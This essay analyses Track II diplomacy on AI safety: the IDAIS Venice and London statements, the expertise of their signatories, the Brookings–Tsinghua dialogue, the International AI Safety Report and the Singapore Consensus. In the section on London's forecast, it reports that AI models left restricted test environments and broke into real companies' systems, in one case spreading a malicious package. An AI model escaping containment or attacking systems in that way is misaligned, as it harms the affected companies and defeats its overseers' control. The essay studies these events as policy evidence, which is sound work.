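A funding figure seems to have been removed from the Venice statement. In the version Gardels printed after the meeting, the proposed global funds for safety research eventually grow to "a third" of AI research and development. The organisers' text has only "a significant fraction". If Gardels had an earlier draft, somebody objected to the figure and the others agreed to remove it.

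But the reply only partly answers the objection, because the convenors choose who negotiates. Bengio, Russell and Zhang had all signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI five months before they convened the first dialogue. So had Hinton, Hadfield, Zeng Yi, Robert Trager, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the chair of the Packard Foundation, which later helped to fund the series. When these people agree at a dialogue that advanced AI is dangerous, that is not new information. Their agreement on what governments should do about it is more informative, because the 2023 statement left that open. LeCun is not among the signatories of the first four dialogue statements. If he signed a text about containing models that can hack, a sceptical official would learn more from it than from another signature by Hinton.

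Most readers also miss the distinction between a dialogue statement and an open letter. Fortune (2024) quoted the Venice text as what "the letter read", and Futurism referred to "the letter's assorted signatories". The organisers share some responsibility, since they too put the laureates' names first.

### Who is competent on which claim

The objection about expertise is easier to test because both full texts are public. The table groups some of their main claims by kind and lists the people best placed to judge each.

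| Statement | Claim or request | Kind | Best judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice | Tests give only a coarse picture of what a model can do | Technical finding | Machine-learning researchers, including Bengio and Hinton |
| Venice | Audits, software records and mechanisms on chips could let states check each other's claims | Technical, largely untried | Cryptographers such as Yao; chip engineers |
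| Venice | AI that surpasses human intelligence is likely within decades | Forecast | Nobody with a proven record |
| Venice | Trusted verification has helped states reach agreements before | History | Historians and arms control negotiators |
| Venice | Engineers should have a personal duty to the public, as doctors do | Policy request | Lawyers such as Hadfield |
| London | AI can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser | Technical finding | Security researchers; the companies that ran the tests |
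| London | AI has designed new organisms that are able to live | Technical finding | Biologists |
| London | Groups with minimal capacity will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year | Forecast | Security agencies that track criminal groups |
| London | Governments should require screening of all orders for synthetic genetic material | Policy request | Biosecurity specialists; trade officials |
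| London | A legal compact should set the thresholds for testing and delay | Policy request | Lawyers and regulators |

The laureates speak with most authority on the Venice text's technical claims, which are mostly about AI models. Yao's early work in cryptography bears directly on how states could check each other's claims, so he is well qualified to endorse that part of the text. The signatories still wrote only that such methods "may" one day make these checks possible.

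The London text relies much more on other sciences. Its claims about operating systems belong to computer security, and its claims about pathogens and laboratory work belong to biology. The claims may well be correct, but the founders cannot vouch for them from their own research, and without references a reader cannot easily find the people who can. A footnote of a few lines naming the virology studies would have answered much of the objection.

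Policy requests make up the largest part of both texts, and the laureates have no special authority on policy. Some of the Venice signatories did, including Hadfield, Cuéllar and the political scientist Trager, who works on international agreements. The charge of celebrity endorsement is therefore a weaker objection to who signed the Venice statement than it looks. It is stronger as a complaint about which signatories readers notice, since few newspaper readers would recognise Trager's name.

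Experts who agree about a danger may still disagree about the remedy. In 2026 a group of security leaders wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director to oppose American export controls on Anthropic's most capable models. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports their argument that the controls take the best tools away from defenders. The security leaders knew at least as much about hacking as the London signatories, who also wanted defenders to have these models early, but with identity checks and delayed release. An official could accept every technical claim in both documents and still have to choose between their recommendations.

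A prize gives readers the least reason to trust a scientist's statement when that statement is a forecast. In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years neural networks would read scans better than people. Ten years later hospitals still train them. He understood the networks as well as anyone, but the forecast also depended on radiologists' other work, and on hospitals, insurers and regulators, about which he had no special knowledge. Similarly, the London forecast about whether criminals will obtain powerful hacking tools depends partly on what models can do, and partly on which companies restrict access, how quickly rivals release open versions, and what criminals find worth the effort.

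### London's forecast so far

The signatories wrote in April 2026 that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year", a prediction that can be checked in April 2027.

Events in the following months support part of it, showing that models can attack real targets without a skilled human operating them. OpenAI acknowledged in July that its models had left a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to InfoCom, Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had breached real companies. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Meta and Google disclosed similar break-ins.

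The forecast, though, was about who would have this ability, and these attacks came from the developers' own models during tests, with no gang or terrorist involved. They are closer to the loss of control that participants in Beijing and Shanghai had warned about, which occurred in a modest form within three months. The London text mentions that risk only near the end, among the "broader set of risks ahead". These incidents therefore don't show that the signatories' forecast was correct, because they fit a different prediction.

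In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* still placed the wider wave of attacks "in the coming months". This second forecast does not confirm the first, and it comes from a company whose own models had just caused an alarming breach. London's forecast is most likely to come true through open models. The security leaders who wrote to Lutnick thought Chinese open-weight models were just months behind the best American ones. If they were right, then before April 2027 a criminal could download a model nearly as strong as the best of April 2026, whatever identity checks American companies impose.

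Even then, people could argue over the result. The signatories did not say which state-level capabilities they meant or how anyone would know that a group had gained them, and a gang might hold such a tool for months without using it. The Chinese translation refers to actors with extremely limited resources where the English has "minimal capacity". Its footnote also defines non-state actors as people acting without a government's authorisation, which the English note leaves out. That affects whether hackers whom a government tolerates or quietly hires count as non-state actors.

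They also expected "significant damage" within the year, without saying how much damage would count as significant. Elsewhere they list the targets they fear for: hospitals, water supplies, the electrical grid, financial markets and air traffic control. If they had predicted that a small criminal group would use AI to shut down one of these by April 2027, anyone could check the prediction against the news without knowing who had signed it.

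## Other ways to organise the talks, and where eminent scientists fit

IDAIS puts famous scientists at the centre of its meetings and publicity. Other organisers have given such people a narrower job, or left them out. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs a dialogue with Tsinghua University that is led by former officials and security specialists. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report and appointed Bengio to chair it. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities, came out of a scientific conference that Singapore's government hosted in 2025.

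| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who gave the mandate | What it produces | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, since 2019 | Former officials, specialists in security and technology policy | The two institutions | A glossary, reports, private exchanges | Officials whom the participants know |
| International AI Safety Report, since 2023 | More than 100 expert authors, plus advisers whom governments nominate | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit | A review of the evidence, without policy recommendations | Governments, before each AI summit |
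| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Researchers from universities, companies and safety institutes | Singapore's government | Research priorities | Laboratories and research funders |

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019 Tsinghua held a special session on AI at a peace and security forum in Beijing. Brookings then approached Fu Ying about a dialogue between China and the United States, and the first round took place that October. Xiao Qian gave this account at an online event in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue from the American side, recalled worrying that two powers building up military AI without talking to each other could stumble into a war neither wanted. He also thought that norms on nuclear weapons had started between the two Cold War superpowers and spread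 to other countries, and he hoped norms on AI would do the same.

The dialogue had held nine rounds by February 2024, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count fourteen by June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. By the time of the online event, Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, was leading the American delegation. Xiao said the pool had nearly 30 experts in China and more than 20 on the American side, though not all of them attend every round. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest fund the dialogue.

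For the first few years the participants published nothing. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos explaining how it understood a topic, and Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. These showed each side that the other understood the dangers, which removed an excuse for cutting corners on safety. Guest and colleagues had hoped that publishing an account of a meeting would achieve this, but these participants achieved it with private memos.

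The participants also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system causes an accident, and deliberately left unclear whose system it was. When the delegations met in person, Chinese and American players were on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios. Each side tended to propose the dangers that worried it most, so Schneider learned from comparing their proposals.

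The glossary is the most tangible product. At the Munich round in February 2024 the teams discussed their first six terms, among them "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they set out to compare the definitions that each government's agencies had already published, and did not try to agree on a common one. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) therefore consists of two parallel glossaries. Progress is slow. In February 2025 the two sides proposed 20 terms for risks from AI and defined nine of them, as Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records, and the teams added a single term in January 2026. (CISS is the Tsinghua centre that runs the Chinese side.)

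Guest and colleagues advised against dwelling on military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as a contest with one winner. The Brookings–Tsinghua participants chose that subject, and their dialogue continued through a pandemic and two changes of American president. It helps to have a former Pentagon official who knows which military questions his old colleagues would like answered. But when a journalist at the online event asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared, Schneider replied that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either military. She added that the United States had published its policies and that the participants were still waiting for Chinese equivalents.

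### The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Kahl told the online event that this was one of the points agreed in the dialogue, and that the participants were proud to see the presidents endorse it. If he is right to link the dialogue to the presidents' statement, specialists with no laureate among their leaders achieved something that IDAIS has yet to match.

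The talks could have influenced what the presidents said in Lima. On 5 April 2024, seven months before they met there, Brookings reported that the two teams shared an understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents' statement used similar wording, and Kahl knew many of the officials who prepared Biden for the meeting.

The US government needed little persuading, though. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" in any decision to use nuclear weapons. A year before Lima, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI's role in nuclear command, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Another expert in the same article thought that "even the craziest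 dictator" could probably agree.

It is harder to explain why Beijing changed its position. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter pointed out that weeks earlier China had refused to sign a text agreed in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he could not speak to China's decision-making, but noted that the two governments did not have this agreement when the presidents met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Chinese members of the dialogue may have explained to their government that it would give up nothing by accepting the principle, but no public record shows that they did. Others credit the official talks in Geneva in May 2024.

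Forrest made the boldest claim, telling the online event that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". The teams published the glossary on 30 August 2024, almost five months after Brookings announced that they agreed on the principle, so the principle cannot have come from the glossary. Forrest was funding the work and had reason to describe its results favourably.

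What the presidents agreed can also be overstated. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, calls it a "clear red line", but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mutual declaration that fell short of a formal agreement. On that account, each country had already decided on the restraint for its own reasons, and the negotiators settled only when and where to announce it. A Track II dialogue could still have helped by letting each government hear beforehand that the other would not refuse, but that would be a much smaller contribution than changing nuclear policy.

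Participants in other talks make similar claims. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* quotes an anonymous former official who thought AI would probably not have been on the presidents' agenda in 2023 without Track II dialogues, because somebody first had to make officials comfortable with such a complicated subject. This is plausible, but as a participant in such talks, the former official has reason to favour this explanation.

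### The missing technical experts

Soon after the Geneva talks, Xu and Sun complained in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, with very few technical experts or people from industry. They feared the talks would dwell on geopolitics and neglect the technology. Sun's centre runs one of the best-known of these dialogues, so Sun has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

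The online event shows what was missing. Ryan Hass of Brookings had noticed that the Chinese team was more sceptical of artificial general intelligence than the American team. Dong Ting of the Tsinghua centre attributed the difference partly to Chinese and Western philosophical traditions and partly to Chinese start-ups' need to make money quickly. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cybersecurity policy, said that, in his personal view, the current technical path would not lead to it. These were reasonable contributions, but a scientist who trains such models could have told both teams which of their expectations the evidence supported. The choice of scientist would have mattered, because Xiao said that Chinese scientists disagreed fiercely about this.

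Xu and Sun also hoped that scientists would take the politics out of the discussion, but Pugwash gives little support to that hope, since its scientists postured along bloc lines whenever relations were bad. They expected academics to concentrate on technical matters without an "alarmist attitude" to existential risk, but the most eminent scientists in the AI dialogues are among the most alarmed people in the field. An engineer who tests models might be a better choice for calm technical advice.

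Including technical experts also brings back the risk of leaks. Guest and Williams, in *Topics for track IIs*, add that such meetings may reveal how advanced one country's systems are. Retired diplomats are unlikely to reveal this by accident.

### A report that governments asked for

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to the climate assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, although it is much smaller and younger. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain provides the secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the independent experts who write the report decide its final content. The report summarises research on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and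 how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies to governments.

This makes Bengio's role different from the one he has at IDAIS. There he is a signatory, lending his reputation to a page or two of claims and requests, some of them outside his field. As chair he leads more than 100 authors, including specialists in the subjects he does not know. They cite the studies they rely on, so a reader who doubts a passage on biology can look up the research. His standing as a laureate may still persuade busy experts to write unpaid and reassure governments that the authors are serious, but readers do not have to take his word for the findings.

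A long report can also describe disagreements that a short statement has to leave out. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report said that some experts thought a loss of human control over AI was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a fairly unlikely risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. IDAIS signatories do not have to acknowledge in their statements that respected colleagues think the danger is imaginary.

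The mandate gave the report an audience but did not guarantee every government's support. The United States supported the first full edition, prepared while Biden was in office. Britain, China and the European Union were among the backers of the 2026 edition, but Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The Trump administration was leaving several international bodies at the time and may not have objected to anything in particular. The report lost the support of the most important government despite having a laureate as chair and the approval of dozens of other governments.

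The report does reach people without the scientific expertise to write it. Xiao, who works on security policy, needed an authority to cite on the science. In the Tsinghua centre's collection of June 2026, she cites "the latest International AI safety report led by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio" for the two dangers she thinks deserve most attention, cyberattacks and biological misuse. She makes about the right use of Bengio's name, mentioning his prize first and the report's 100 authors immediately afterwards.

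### The Singapore conference

On 26 April 2025 Singapore's government brought AI researchers together to agree on what the field should study to make AI safe. The timing was convenient because the ICLR machine-learning conference was meeting in the city that week. Researchers from Anthropic and xAI took part alongside academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the companies missing from the first four IDAIS lists, also attended. An employer that would hesitate to send someone to a Beijing meeting that issues a statement on red lines may see no harm in a day of scientific discussion in a friendly country where its staff already are.

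The planning committee started from the International AI Safety Report and divided the research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and correcting them in use. The document also explains why rivals might share some of this work, much as competing aircraft manufacturers share safety information. It has 88 co-signatories from 11 countries, according to Yaqi Li's essay for China Focus, which presents it as proof that researchers from rival nations can agree while their governments drift apart.

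The Singapore participants were agreeing to something fairly easy, because a list of research questions requires no one to give anything up and a company can sign it without delaying a product. But signatories of the London statement were asking governments to hold back some models. Singapore's organisers gained wider participation by asking for less. The list's effect will depend on whether funders and laboratories pay for the research on it, which is easier to check than whether a minister has read a statement.

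### Choices open to a convenor

A convenor can use a famous scientist to fill the room and still borrow from these arrangements. Each adjustment costs something.

The most obvious alternative is to pair the laureates with people who can brief officials. Guest and colleagues expected most of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to the organisations they belong to, and advised choosing people well connected to the groups the organisers want to influence. In the series that met in Thailand, the American team saw Pentagon officials before the meeting and planned to see them again afterwards. The former official in DefenseScoop's account described talking to old colleagues "over a beer". However, participants who expect their words to reach the Pentagon will be more careful, and those who don't may feel deceived. Contacts also lose value when governments change. A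 former Biden official had far easier access to the White House in 2024 than in 2026. R. David Edelman, a former official who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue for seven years, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that a Track II can never claim more access than official talks. He thinks it can offer better ideas, which governments may take up or disown. Officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" of their own.

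Hass gives the example of the Biden administration's one official meeting with China on AI, which he calls "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they would achieve. Specialists who had spent years discussing the same subjects with Chinese counterparts could have warned both delegations about the mismatch. Bengio or Hinton could have explained the risks of AI, but would not have been much help with the agenda.

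Specialists could also write the text. Guest and colleagues recommend splitting participants into working groups when the whole meeting is stuck, partly because the organisers can then choose people with the right expertise for each question. They repeat an example from a handbook on unofficial diplomacy, in which Indian and Pakistani submariners might get further than the full group because they share a trade. If biologists had drafted the passage on pathogens in London and the organisers had named them, an official would have known whom to ask. This approach takes more time and produces a longer text that fewer journalists will read. Eminent scientists who travel to a meeting to sign paragraphs written by others may also decide not to come the next year.

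IDAIS already holds the scientists' session before the officials arrive, as it did in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. This protects the scientists from pressure to write what officials would like to read, and spares the officials from reacting to half-formed ideas. But the officials know which office could carry out a request, and they see it after the scientists have finished arguing, when they can only applaud or suggest small changes. A short session with former officials halfway through the drafting could help, though the scientists might drop a good idea because someone experienced tells them it is unrealistic.

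The organisers could also publish only some of the names, as Guest and colleagues suggest, and say that the list is incomplete. Governments would still know who came, since according to the guide it is neither possible nor desirable to hide the guests from them. But the published names would usually be the famous ones. A list of three laureates and "others" would look even more like a celebrity endorsement than the present lists, and it would leave out the specialists whose expertise might counter that impression. Those left off would also lose the credit for working on the problem, which is one reason to attend.

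A prominent dissenter would make the agreement more informative. Guest and colleagues want participants to hold varied opinions of the other countries, but they don't say the same about opinions on AI. They advise choosing people who want to solve the problem under discussion, which LeCun might say does not exist. If he came, he could weaken the text or refuse to sign it, and newspapers would probably report the refusal. A convenor could limit the damage by choosing a subject on which LeCun already partly agrees, such as denying internet access to models that can hack. The convenor could also print disagreements in the text, as the International AI Safety Report does, but an official who would rather do nothing could then quote them.

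### A small circle

These alternatives overlap more than the table suggests. Bengio chairs the report, co-founded IDAIS and sat on the committee that planned the Singapore conference, as did Russell, Zhang and Xue Lan. Russell, Yao, Zhang and Hinton were senior advisers to the report's first full edition. Fu Ying signed three IDAIS statements and helped create the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and the Berggruen Institute has supported both dialogues. The guide for organisers also comes from within this group, since Heide co-wrote it.

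Familiarity makes the work easier, because people who have argued in Venice already know one another when they meet in Singapore. But the report, the Consensus and an IDAIS statement come partly from the same people, so an official who finds the same warning in all three should not count them as three independent opinions. The group is also fragile. Yao is about 80 and Hinton is only a year younger, and several channels would suffer at once if Beijing withdrew its favour from Yao or Washington barred Bengio's colleagues from dealing with Tsinghua.

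Guest and colleagues discuss how many newcomers to bring to each meeting but don't recommend a fixed proportion. New people make more connections, while people who keep meeting trust each other more and already know the rules. A series that depends on a few eminent scientists is probably safer if it brings in younger colleagues while the founders can still introduce them, even if the first meetings go more slowly.

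The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has already been through one such change. Meserole left Brookings to run an association of AI companies, and other people took over the American side. The rounds continued, and Meserole still attended some of them. IDAIS has not yet had to hold a meeting without Bengio, Russell, Yao or Zhang as a convenor.
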